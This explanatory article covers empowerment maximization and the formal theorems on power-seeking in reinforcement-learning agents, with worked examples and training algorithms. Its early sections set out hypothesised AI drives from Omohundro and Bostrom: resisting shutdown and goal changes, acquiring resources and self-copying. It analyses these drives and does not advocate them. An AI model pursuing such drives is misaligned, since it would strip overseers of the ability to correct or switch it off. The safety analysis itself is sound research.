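# Empowerment maximization and formal results on power-seeking

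## What do empowerment and power-seeking mean here?

An artificial agent can seek control over its surroundings for two reasons. Control may help it reach another goal, as when a chess program protects its power supply so that it can keep playing. Or its designers may reward control itself, in which case the program would protect the supply even if it had no chess to play. Each case has its own mathematical theory. Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can determine what happens next, and some agents learn by maximizing it. In a set of theorems about reward-driven agents, power-seeking means choosing actions that leave the agent able to achieve many different goals. The theorems give conditions under which such actions are better for most goals. The two terms sound alike, and the question here is whether training an agent to maximize empowerment is the same as training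 it to seek power.

Philosophers call these two reasons terminal and instrumental. A person values something terminally if they value it for its own sake, and instrumentally if they value it as a means to something else. Someone saving for a house values money instrumentally, while a miser values it terminally. The two may behave alike for years, until a house comes up for sale and only the person who wanted a house spends the money.

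The theories have separate origins. Empowerment comes from artificial life, a field that builds simulated and robotic creatures to understand living ones. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in *Empowerment* and a companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), as a universal measure that an animal or a robot could use to decide which situations to prefer, without a designer having to write a new measure for each task. The power-seeking theorems come from AI safety. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) wrote *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which the NeurIPS conference published in 2021, to clarify a dispute. Some researchers expected highly capable agents to seek resources and power whatever their goals, while others replied that this worry attributed human instincts to machines. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues argue that their measure of power matches intuition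 in some situations where empowerment does not.

### The instrumental convergence thesis

The expectation at the centre of that dispute goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. His recurring example is a robot that plays chess. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduced the argument to a few conditionals. If the robot's goal is to play good chess, it should try to stay switched on, because it can't play when it is off. If more resources would improve its play, it should try to get them. By the same logic, it has reasons to resist changes to its goal, copy itself and improve its own algorithms.

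The argument does not depend on chess or on the machinery inside the robot. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, calls a system intelligent if it takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whether it runs on neural networks or theorem provers. He allows exceptions. A system whose goal is to turn itself off has no reason to protect itself. A system might alter its own goals if storing them takes up a lot of space, or if a visible commitment to retaliate would deter an opponent. Omohundro thinks most real systems will not resemble these odd cases. That is a judgement about which goals real systems have, and the conditionals do not establish it.

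The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this idea the instrumental convergence thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) states that attaining certain instrumental values would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of situations and final goals (his term for terminal goals), so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His candidates are self-preservation, keeping one's present final goals intact, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He thought "drive" an unhelpful word for these because it suggests an inner urge, whereas filing a tax return serves nearly any plan and we wouldn't say people have a drive to do it.

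Even a modest goal can fall under the thesis. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only aim is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check the count again and again, and if checking takes nothing that matters to it, it has no reason to stop. The thesis covers a wide range of goals and situations but not all of them, and Bostrom lists circumstances that weaken the incentive to gain intelligence or resources. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence. An agent without efficient technology for gathering resources may find the gathering not worth the effort, and one that arrives late may find that rivals already hold everything.

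There is also a gap in the thesis between what would be useful to an agent and what the agent will do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits Bostrom's sentence into two claims: Goal Realization, that certain things would help with a wide range of goals, and Goal Pursuit, that a wide range of agents would probably pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. Similarly, a proof that control is useful for most goals does not, on its own, predict how any particular machine will behave. Arguments for AI catastrophe need the still stronger claim that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. One can accept these distinctions without sharing Thorstad's wider scepticism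 about the risk.

We don't need a convergence argument to explain why an agent whose reward is control has a reason to seek it. The agent has that reason whether or not control would be useful for anything else.

### Rewards, policies and optimal value

To state the thesis precisely enough to prove it, Turner and colleagues used the standard setting from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards. This setting, called a Markov decision process, consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for every state and action, the probabilities of the states that can come next. Those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. For example, if a delivery robot works in a corridor with ten doors, its state is the door where it stands, and its actions are to move left, move right or wait.

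A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, such as "always move right". A reward function assigns a number to every state, say 1 for standing at door seven and 0 for anywhere else. The discount rate is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward is multiplied for each step of delay. At a discount rate of 0.9, a reward of 1 two steps ahead counts for 0.81 now. An agent is more patient when its discount rate is closer to 1.

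The optimal value of a state is the largest total of discounted reward, on average, that any policy can collect from there. At door seven, the robot does best by waiting, which earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, for a total of 10. From door five, the same rewards start two steps later, so the optimal value there is 8.1. An optimal policy is one that attains the optimal value from every state. Turner and colleagues use optimal policies to stand in for highly intelligent agents, and leave real trained systems to future work.

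Optimal value describes how well an agent could do at one goal. Turner and colleagues adopt a view from philosophy on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money gives power because it helps with many goals, and a person in physical restraints has little power because most goals are harder for them to achieve. Their measure, written POWER, is an agent's normalized average optimal value from a state, over a distribution of reward functions. They treat power-seeking as a comparison between actions, where one action seeks more power than another if, on average, it leads to states with higher POWER. The agent need not care about power. A robot whose reward function concerns only parcels may be seeking power in this sense when it walks towards the middle of the corridor because its parcel is for door five.

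### Information and influence

Klyubin and colleagues started with examples of what benefits different organisms. A bacterium does well where there is more sugar, a chimpanzee gains from social status, and a person gains from money in the bank. Sugar, status and money have little in common physically, but having more of any of them gives an organism more options. Players of the board game Othello had found something similar when they began to count mobility, the number of moves open to a player, and to prefer positions with more of it.

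Counting moves is too crude as a general measure, though. Two actions may have the same result, and one action may have different results on different occasions. Klyubin and colleagues therefore turned to information theory, the mathematics that Claude Shannon developed for communication over noisy lines. Its basic quantity is entropy, the average uncertainty about an outcome before anyone observes it:

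$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a fair eight-sided die has 3 bits. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

Here $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains, on average, once $Y$ is known.

A box has four buttons and a lamp. Button A turns the lamp red, button B turns it green, and buttons C and D both turn it blue. Someone presses one button, chosen with equal probability, so the entropy of the choice is 2 bits. An observer who sees red or green knows which button was pressed, but one who sees blue still has two equally likely candidates, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Blue comes up half the time, so the remaining uncertainty averages 0.5 bits, and the mutual information between button and colour is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 bits.

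If the person presses C and D half as often as A and B, all three colours are equally likely, and the mutual information rises to $\log_2 3$, about 1.58 bits. This is the channel capacity of the box, the largest mutual information between input and output that any input distribution achieves. It depends on the wiring, not on how the person presses the buttons. If the lamp changed colour at random, whatever the person pressed, the capacity would be zero, and extra buttons would not raise it.

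Unlike mutual information, capacity also has a direction, because it assumes someone can freely set the input. The colour carries as much information about the button as the button does about the colour, so mutual information alone cannot show which one controls the other. Klyubin and colleagues wanted this causal reading, and they treated an agent's actions as the buttons and its body and surroundings as the box. Empowerment is the channel capacity from an agent's next $n$ actions to the state (or observation) that follows them, where $n$ is the horizon.

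Klyubin and colleagues measured an agent's influence at its own sensors, so control that the agent can never perceive does not count towards its empowerment. For example, if a patient can make a particular neuron fire but never perceives any effect of it, this ability does not raise the patient's empowerment, even if a neurosurgeon can see the neuron firing. If an agent observes its whole state, all of its influence over that state counts.

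Empowerment concerns what an agent could do. For example, a traveller at a crossroads has several roads open even while sitting still. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) stress that the pattern of actions that achieves the channel capacity is only used to calculate empowerment, and that an agent guided by empowerment usually won't follow it.

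Salge and colleagues use empowerment as an intrinsic reward, which an agent computes from its own interaction with its environment and not from a task. Curiosity, a better-known intrinsic reward, typically rewards an agent for what it has learned along the way, whereas empowerment depends on the futures open to the agent from its present state. Their discussion of evolution complicates the example of the saver and the miser. Natural selection can favour animals that seek control because, on average, control helps them survive and reproduce, but an animal may still pursue control for its own sake, even when it does harm. Designers who reward a robot for empowerment may likewise have a further purpose, such as a machine that keeps itself out of trouble before it has any task. Control is then instrumental for the designers but terminal in the robot's reward.

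### The hub example

POWER and empowerment are easier to compare in an environment small enough to work through by hand. The example below, invented for this explanation, has six states, and every move always succeeds.

| State | Where the agent can be one step later |
|---|---|
| Start | Off or Hub |
| Off | Off only |
| Hub | Hub, room X, room Y or room Z |
| Room X | Room X only |
| Room Y | Room Y only |
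| Room Z | Room Z only |

The agent begins at Start and must immediately move to either Off or Hub. Off works like a shutdown, so an agent that enters it stays there forever. At Hub, the agent can stay for any length of time or move to any of the three rooms, but it can never leave a room once it enters.

Turner and colleagues call a state terminal if every action taken there leads straight back to it. Off and the three rooms are terminal states. A terminal state need not have terminal value to the agent, which may end up in room Y forever without caring about it. Hub is not terminal, because staying there is only one of four choices. The layout contains no rewards, so the same six states can model an agent with any goal, including one rewarded only for its own empowerment.

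## How is empowerment defined and calculated?

Natural selection gives an individual animal very little feedback, because an animal can't learn from a mistake that kills it. Klyubin and colleagues looked for a quantity that an individual could use during its own life to tell better situations from worse ones. Bodies already do this in a limited way when they regulate temperature and blood sugar, but the variables to regulate had to evolve separately in different kinds of organism. Klyubin and colleagues wanted a single quantity that would cover sugar, status and money, and that each organism could estimate from its immediate surroundings.

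Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment — An Introduction*, illustrate the idea with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, and they can decide this without a bottle in front of them and without estimating how it would affect their survival. On this view, people value being prepared, and being prepared usually helps survival. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that it is still a hypothesis that evolution gave animals a drive like this, but the mathematics does not depend on it.

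### The formula

The empowerment of a state $s$ at horizon $n$ is

$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_{t+n} \mid S_t = s)$$

The agent is in state $s$ at time $t$. $A^n$ is a sequence of its next $n$ actions, one per step, and $S_{t+n}$ is the state it ends up in. $I$ is the mutual information between $A^n$ and $S_{t+n}$. The distribution $p(a^n)$ gives a probability to every possible sequence, and the maximum of $I$ over all such distributions is a channel capacity.

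The formula depends only on the horizon, the agent's actions and the probabilities of what follows them. It has no term for reward, sugar or money. Researchers still use it in this form. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026), for instance, gives it as the standard definition.

We can write the mutual information as a difference between two entropies:

$$I(A^n; S_{t+n} \mid s) = H(S_{t+n} \mid s) - H(S_{t+n} \mid A^n, s)$$

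$H(S_{t+n} \mid s)$ is the outcome entropy, the uncertainty about the end state for someone who knows where the agent starts but not what it will do. $H(S_{t+n} \mid A^n, s)$ is the uncertainty that remains once they also know the actions, which comes from randomness the agent does not control. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, describes the combination as a preference for varied outcomes that stay controllable.

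Suppose a drone can fly north, south, east or west, and picks one of the four at random. In still air, each move takes it to a different square, so the outcome entropy is 2 bits. Knowing the move removes all the uncertainty, so the empowerment is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. Now suppose a storm drops the drone on one of 16 squares at random, whichever move it picks. The outcome entropy rises to 4 bits, but knowing the move removes none of the uncertainty, so the empowerment is 4 − 4 = 0 bits. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction between diversity that an agent can deliberately produce and diversity that comes from noise.

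However, noise lowers empowerment only when it makes the outcomes of different actions overlap. Suppose a light breeze carries the drone to one of two squares after each move, with equal probability, and the pairs for the four moves do not overlap. The outcome entropy is 3 bits and the remaining uncertainty is 1 bit, so the empowerment is still 2 bits. The drone can't choose its exact landing square, but anyone who sees where it lands can tell which way it tried to fly.

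Mutual information is symmetric, so we can also write it as the uncertainty about the actions minus the uncertainty that remains after seeing the end state. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) uses this version to count two courses of action as different if an observer can work out from the end state which one the agent followed. This version is also easier to estimate, because a neural network can learn to guess the actions from the end state.

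### Counting reachable states

Empowerment is simple to calculate in a deterministic environment, where each sequence of actions has only one possible result. Knowing the actions then leaves no uncertainty about the end state, so empowerment equals the largest outcome entropy that the agent can produce. A variable with $k$ possible values has an entropy of at most $\log_2 k$, which it reaches when all the values are equally likely. An agent can always make its end states equally likely by picking one sequence for each of them and giving these sequences equal probabilities. Therefore

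$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \log_2 |R_n(s)|$$

where $R_n(s)$ is the set of states that the agent can occupy after exactly $n$ steps, and $|R_n(s)|$ is their number.

From door five, the delivery robot in the corridor can be at three doors after one step, so its one-step empowerment is $\log_2 3$, about 1.58 bits. With two steps it has nine possible action sequences but only five possible end states, doors three to seven, because some sequences end at the same door. Its two-step empowerment is therefore $\log_2 5$, about 2.32 bits. At door one, a wall blocks any move to the left, so the robot's one-step empowerment is only 1 bit.

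Klyubin and colleagues first demonstrated the measure in a maze of 10 × 10 squares. At each step the agent could move in one of four directions or stay put, which gives 3,125 possible sequences over the five steps they considered. In this maze, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of squares the agent could reach. It ranged from 3.46 bits (11 squares) at the most confined position to 5.52 bits (46 squares) at the best connected one.

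There are also two general limits on empowerment, with or without noise. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either variable. With $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions there are $|\mathcal{A}|^n$ sequences, whose entropy is at most $n\log_2|\mathcal{A}|$, and the entropy of the end state is at most $\log_2|\mathcal{S}|$, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states. So

$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) \le \min\left(n\log_2|\mathcal{A}|,\; \log_2|\mathcal{S}|\right)$$

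In the maze, the actions limit empowerment to about 11.6 bits, and the states limit it to about 6.64 bits. The highest empowerment of any square is below both limits because the agent cannot cross the whole maze in five steps.

### Empowerment in the hub example

Every move in the hub example succeeds, so we only need to count states.

| State | Empowerment at $n = 1$ | Empowerment at $n \ge 2$ |
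|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 bit | $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits |
| Off | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Hub | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Rooms X, Y and Z | 0 bits | 0 bits |

An agent in Off or in one of the rooms has only one possible future, so its empowerment is $\log_2 1 = 0$. From Hub it can end up in Hub, X, Y or Z at any horizon, because a longer horizon adds action sequences but no new end states. From Start it can reach Off or Hub in one step, and Off, Hub, X, Y or Z in two or more steps, but it can't return to Start.

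The value for Start at a horizon of two also shows why the definition needs a maximum. An agent that chose evenly between Off and Hub, and then evenly among the four moves at Hub, would end in Off half the time and in each of the other four states one time in eight. Its outcome entropy would be 2 bits. To reach 2.32 bits, it must go to Off only one time in five, though an agent that values empowerment still has no reason to go there.

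Hub has more empowerment than Start at a horizon of one step, but Start has more at longer horizons, because an agent at Start can still choose Off as well as everything that Hub offers. This reversal does not affect behaviour here, since the agent has to leave Start immediately and Hub always has more empowerment than Off. If the agent could wait at Start, Start's empowerment would be $\log_2 3$ (about 1.58 bits) at a horizon of one and $\log_2 6$ (about 2.58 bits) at longer horizons. An agent that always moved to the available state with the most empowerment would then go to Hub if it used a horizon of one, but would wait at Start forever if it used a horizon of two.

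Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death and argue that maximizing empowerment therefore gives an agent a natural aversion to dying. The hub example supports this, since an agent maximizing empowerment avoids Off. But it avoids the three rooms just as strongly, because empowerment is 0 bits both when the agent is switched off and when it is in a room it can't leave.

### Noise and the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

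Counting no longer works when actions have uncertain results, and the best probabilities for the actions are harder to guess. The usual method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Blahut and Arimoto each published in 1972. It starts with any probabilities for the actions and improves them step by step. At each round, it gives every action a score for how much its results differ from the average result:

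$$d(a) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s' \mid s, a)}{q(s')}, \qquad q(s') = \sum_{a} p(a)\,p(s' \mid s, a)$$

Here $s'$ runs over the possible end states, and $q(s')$ is the probability of each one under the current action probabilities. An action scores highly if its results are unlike what usually happens. The algorithm goes as follows:

1. Give every action the same probability.
2. Calculate $q(s')$ for each end state, and then $d(a)$ for each action.
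3. Estimate the capacity as the average score, $\sum_a p(a)\,d(a)$.
4. Multiply the probability of each action by $2^{d(a)}$, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the estimate changes by less than some small threshold.

The starting probabilities need not be equal, but none of them can be zero, because multiplication would leave it at zero forever.

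For example, a robot in front of a stiff door can wait, which leaves the door shut, or push, which opens it half the time. If the robot waits or pushes with equal probability, the door ends up shut with probability 0.75 and open with probability 0.25. The score for waiting is $\log_2(1/0.75)$, about 0.415. The score for pushing is $0.5\log_2(0.5/0.75) + 0.5\log_2(0.5/0.25)$, about 0.208. Because waiting has the higher score, the algorithm makes it more likely in the next round.

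| Round | Probability of pushing | Score for waiting | Score for pushing | Estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 |
| 2 | 0.464 | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 |
| 3 | 0.441 | 0.359 | 0.271 | 0.320 |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

The estimate rises towards $\log_2(5/4)$, about 0.322 bits, which is the robot's one-step empowerment. At the limit both actions have the same score, so shifting probability between them brings no further gain. If pushing always worked, the robot would have 1 bit. It has less than a third of that when pushing works half the time, because a shut door might mean that the robot waited or that it pushed and failed.

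For longer horizons, the same algorithm treats each sequence of actions as a single action. The computation grows quickly, because an agent with five actions has 3,125 sequences of five steps and almost ten million of ten steps.

In deterministic environments, Salge and colleagues estimate empowerment by trying a random sample of action sequences, counting the different end states, and taking the logarithm. The estimate is never too high, but it is too low whenever the sample misses an end state. Sampling is least reliable when an agent can reach many end states that random sequences rarely find. If there are ten end states and a random sequence is equally likely to lead to any of them, 50 samples find nearly all ten. But if 91% of sequences lead to one state and 1% lead to each of the other nine, their formula predicts that 50 samples will find only four or five.

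Continuous environments raise a different problem. A pendulum's angle can take any value in a range, and an agent with perfectly precise actions and sensors could in principle send unlimited information through that one number. Researchers therefore assume some noise, as *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) does by adding it to the sensors, and put a limit on the power of the agent's actions. For weak actions, Tiomkin and colleagues approximate the environment as linear, so that the capacity becomes

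$$\max_{\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\ldots}\ \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \ln(1 + \rho_i\sigma_i)$$

where $\rho_i$ expresses how strongly the agent's actions can move the future state in direction $i$, and $\sigma_i$ is the power that it spends on that direction out of a fixed total. The natural logarithm gives the answer in nats, each worth about 1.44 bits. The agent has most empowerment in states where small actions make a large difference later on. Using this method, Tiomkin and colleagues balanced simulated inverted pendulums without giving the controller any reward for balancing. The size of the result depends partly on how much noise and power the researcher assumes.

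### How far ahead to look

Calculating empowerment involves several choices, including the horizon, which can change which states have the highest empowerment. If the horizon is too short, empowerment doesn't reflect most of the agent's surroundings. With a one-step horizon, an agent in a closed cell with walls just beyond its reach has the same empowerment as an agent in an open field.

If the horizon is too long, all states may have the same empowerment. In a maze of 100 squares, an agent with 100 steps can get from any square to any other, so every square has an empowerment of $\log_2 100$ and the agent has no reason to prefer one to another. Sensors that are too detailed have a similar effect. For example, if an agent's sensors record every action it has taken, every action sequence leads to a different reading, and all states have the maximum value of $n\log_2|\mathcal{A}|$. Salge and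 colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which an agent that can do and perceive everything finds no situation better than another.

Empowerment calculated over a short horizon can reflect the wider environment. Klyubin and colleagues found that squares with high five-step empowerment in their maze also tended to have a short average distance to all other squares, including those more than five steps away. This works when the environment is similar throughout, but fails if something important lies just beyond the horizon, such as a movable box six steps away from an agent looking five steps ahead. Salge and colleagues wrote in 2013 that no one had worked out in general when local empowerment reflects the wider environment.

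### What the agent perceives and can do

Klyubin and colleagues (2005) measured the effect of actions on an agent's sensor readings, whereas the formula above uses the whole state. This choice determines which effects count as different. For example, turning a page with the left hand or the right leads to the same page but feels different. The two count as one action if the output is only the visible page, but as two if it also includes the sensations of turning it.

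A series of simulations in the original work shows how much this matters. Klyubin and colleagues placed a box in the middle of a grid and calculated five-step empowerment around it. They varied whether the agent could push the box and whether it could perceive where the box was:

| | Agent perceives the box | Agent does not perceive the box |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent can push the box** | Empowerment is higher near the box | Empowerment is the same everywhere |
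| **Agent can't push the box** | Empowerment is lower near the box | Empowerment is lower near the box |

When the agent can push the box and see it, two routes to the same square may leave the box in different places, which adds outcomes. If the agent can't see the box, these outcomes look identical to it, so the box's different positions don't affect the agent's empowerment. Seeing a box that won't move makes no difference to empowerment, because the box is only an obstacle. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) gives a similar example, in which a robot can push a box but can't sense where it is.

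Designers can direct an agent by choosing which sensors are used to calculate its empowerment. If they use location sensors alone, the agent will value being able to move around but not other kinds of influence. Empowerment can therefore reflect a designer's judgement about which parts of the world matter, even though it seems free of any goal.

An agent's estimate of its own empowerment also depends on what it knows about its current state. Salge and colleagues describe an agent on an endless grid with four moves and a sensor that shows its coordinates. If the agent knows where it is, it can predict a different reading for each move, and its estimate is 2 bits. If it has no idea where it is, it can't predict the reading after any move, and its estimate is zero, even though its moves have the same physical effects in both cases.

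Empowerment also depends on which actions are counted. Adding an action can raise empowerment if it has a new effect, but not if it only duplicates the effect of another. Gregor and colleagues leave out actions that an agent could take but has not learned to use, arguing that an option is of no use to an agent unable to learn it. On this view, an agent should look for places where it will have the most control after learning, which may not be where it has the most control today.

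### Fixed sequences and reacting policies

In the original definition, called open-loop empowerment, an agent commits to all $n$ actions in advance and observes only the final result. In the closed-loop version, each action can depend on what the agent has observed so far. This may matter a great deal in a noisy environment, but it does not change which final states the agent can reach in a deterministic one, because an agent that knows the rules can predict everything it will observe.

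Suppose a lamp flashes red or green at random, and a robot then presses one of two buttons. After a red flash, the left button sends it to the left room and the right button to the right room. After a green flash, the buttons are reversed. If the robot has to choose a button before the flash, it is equally likely to end up in either room whichever button it chooses, so it has 0 bits of empowerment over its final room. If it can choose after seeing the flash, it can determine which room it ends up in, so it has 1 bit.

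Salge and colleagues suspected in 2013 that closing the loop would change little in most scenarios while making the calculation much harder. Gregor and colleagues later built a grid where it made a large difference. A narrow corridor led to an open square with two types of cell, laid out like a chessboard. On one type only left and right were safe, and on the other only up and down. Any other action sent the agent to a trap that it could rarely escape. Safe moves sometimes failed, so an agent following a fixed sequence would soon lose track of which type of cell it was on. Open-loop empowerment in the square was therefore low, and it fell further as the horizon grew from one to six steps. By this measure, the agent should have stayed in the corridor. But agents that observed their position learned to travel safely to many parts of the square, so the open-loop measure had ranked one of the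 most useful areas among the worst.

Feedback also complicates the mathematics. If an agent simply copies the last colour of a randomly changing lamp, its actions and the colours share a lot of information, even though it has no influence over the lamp. Ordinary mutual information would wrongly count this as control. Philippe Capdepuy proposed replacing it with directed information, which the information theorist James Massey had introduced in 1990:

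$$I(A_{1:n} \to S_{1:n}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(A_{1:i}; S_i \mid S_{1:i-1})$$

Here $A_{1:i}$ means the first $i$ actions and $S_{1:i-1}$ the states before step $i$. Each term in the formula measures how much the actions so far add to a prediction of the next state, given the earlier states. For the agent copying the lamp, every term is zero. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) starts from directed information because this measure covers agents that react as well as agents that do not. The paper also describes a conservation law, under which the mutual information between actions and observations equals the information flowing from actions to observations plus the information flowing from observations to actions.

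This version usually includes the agent's whole path, not just its final state. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) defines empowerment this way for a person who can watch what happens and respond. The result is always at least as large as the open-loop, final-state value. The limit of $n\log_2|\mathcal{A}|$ still applies, but $\log_2|\mathcal{S}|$ does not, because there can be many more paths than states. In a deterministic environment, the value is the logarithm of the number of different paths.

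Counting paths changes the hub example, giving Hub more empowerment than Start at every horizon. An agent at Hub can stay there for all $n$ steps, or enter one of three rooms at any of the $n$ steps, which makes $3n + 1$ paths. An agent at Start can go to Off, or go to Hub and continue from there for $n - 1$ steps, which makes $3n - 1$ paths. At a horizon of two, Hub has seven paths, about 2.81 bits, while Start has five, about 2.32 bits. Entering room X on the first step and entering it on the second count as different outcomes, and this extra choice of timing at Hub adds more paths than the option of going to Off adds at Start.

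## How are agents trained on empowerment, and what do they do?

A simple way for an agent to act on empowerment is to calculate it for each state that its next action could lead to, then move to the state where it is highest. Salge and colleagues and Tiomkin and colleagues built agents that follow this rule. They gave the agents exact models of their simulated worlds, so the agents planned ahead without learning anything. An agent needs training when it has no such model, or when its world has too many states to go through one by one.

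### Two meanings of maximizing empowerment

Training cannot raise the empowerment of a state. Belikov (2026) points out in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* that empowerment is already a maximum over all the ways the agent could act. It depends on the state, the environment and the available actions, but not on the agent's policy. According to *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025), an agent can increase its empowerment only by moving to a more empowered state or by changing itself or its environment.

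Researchers use "empowerment maximization" for two kinds of training. One teaches an agent to use the capacity it has at a given state. For example, a robot arm may be physically able to put a cube in a hundred places, while its untrained policy always knocks the cube off the table. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) use the term "effective empowerment" for the number of bits that a particular set of policies actually conveys. Training can raise this number, but never above the empowerment of the state. The other kind teaches an agent to go to states where empowerment is high.

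These two aims conflict in the hub example. To use its full capacity at Hub, an agent must choose with equal probability among four options, staying or moving to one of the three rooms, which conveys 2 bits. But three times out of four it ends up in a room, where it has no empowerment. An agent trained to occupy empowered states stays at Hub forever. It has 2 bits of empowerment at every step, but its behaviour conveys no information because it always takes the same action.

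Belikov describes a reward that combines the aims. At each step, the agent's reward is the information that its choice of action conveys about the next state, and the agent learns to maximize the discounted total. At Hub, with a discount rate of 0.9, the best policy under this reward is to stay with probability about 0.77 at each step and otherwise enter a room at random. A more patient agent would stay longer on average. Only the preference for empowered states resembles power-seeking, so an experiment's relevance to power-seeking depends on which aim it used.

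### Guessing the action from the outcome

Both kinds of training need an estimate of mutual information, and the usual method is to train a neural network to guess which action the agent took. It relies on mutual information written as the uncertainty about the action minus the uncertainty that remains after seeing the outcome:

$$I(A;S' \mid s) = H(A \mid s) - H(A \mid S', s)$$

Here $A$ is an action or a sequence of actions, and $S'$ is the state that follows. The first term is easy to calculate, because the agent knows its probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of picking each action. The second term depends on $p(a \mid s', s)$, the true probability of each action given the outcome. The agent could calculate this only if it knew the rules of its environment.

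Researchers therefore train a network, called a decoder, to estimate this probability from examples. Its estimate is $q(a \mid s', s)$. On average, no decoder can have less uncertainty about the action than one that knows the true probabilities. Putting the decoder's estimate into the formula can therefore only make the result too low:

$$I(A;S' \mid s) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 q(a \mid s', s) - \log_2 \pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

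The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the agent's experience. David Barber and Felix Agakov derived this result, known as a variational lower bound, in 2003. The gap between the two sides is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between $p$ and $q$, which measures how far the decoder's probabilities are from the true ones and is zero only when they match.

In the stiff-door example, the robot waits or pushes with equal probability, and a push opens the door half the time. The uncertainty about its action is therefore 1 bit, and the true mutual information is 0.311 bits. Suppose a half-trained decoder has learned that an open door means a push, but still assigns equal probability to waiting and pushing when the door is shut. The door ends up shut three times out of four, so the decoder's remaining uncertainty averages 0.75 bits, and the bound gives 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 bits. With more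 training, the decoder would learn that a shut door means waiting two times out of three, and the estimate would rise to 0.311 bits. Reaching the robot's empowerment of 0.322 bits also requires changing the action probabilities so that the robot pushes only 40% of the time.

An estimate based on this bound can therefore be too low if the decoder is inaccurate or if the agent does not choose its actions in the way that conveys the most information.

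Researchers could instead train a network to predict the outcome from the action. Belikov considers this harder in most environments, because many outcomes may follow from a state while only a few actions could explain any particular outcome. A simple predictor may also fail when two outcomes are likely, because it predicts a point halfway between them, where neither occurs.

### Mohamed and Rezende's algorithm

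In *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Mohamed and Rezende (2015) turned the bound into a training method that works directly from images. Their decoder takes the states before and after a sequence of actions and predicts the actions one at a time. It learns from the agent's recent experience, just as an image classifier learns from labelled photographs.

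A second component, the source, proposes the action sequences. For a fixed decoder, the best source gives each sequence a probability proportional to $e^{\beta u(s,a)}$, where $u(s,a)$ is the average log-probability that the decoder gives to the sequence after seeing its outcome. Sequences with recognizable outcomes therefore become more common. The number $\beta$ comes from a limit that Mohamed and Rezende put on the entropy of the source, because the optimization can otherwise diverge in continuous environments. The empowerment estimate is then

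$$\hat{\mathcal{E}}(s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln Z(s), \qquad Z(s) = \sum_a e^{\beta u(s,a)}$$

This sum has one term for every possible sequence, so it soon becomes too long to calculate. Mohamed and Rezende train another network to estimate $\ln Z(s)$ directly. Once trained, this network estimates a state's empowerment in a single pass.

The neural networks need much less computation than the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which cannot feasibly enumerate the $2^{400}$ possible versions of a black-and-white image of 20 × 20 pixels. The computation they need also grows only in proportion to the horizon, not exponentially.

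The algorithm trains the source and decoder to use the capacity at each state. The agent uses the resulting estimates to choose the action whose next state will be, on average, the most empowered. Mohamed and Rezende used this one-step rule, but they note that an agent could also plan to maximize its total empowerment over the long term.

### Survival and building in small worlds

Mohamed and Rezende first tested their estimates in grid worlds with at most 400 states, where they could also calculate the exact values. All their experiments used a horizon of five steps. In a world of two rooms, the estimated and exact values had a correlation of 1.00 when rounded to two decimal places. In the worlds they compared, both methods found the highest empowerment in the same places: the centre of a large room, the middle of a cross-shaped room, and near the doors between two rooms. An agent using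 the estimates would therefore behave like one using the exact values.

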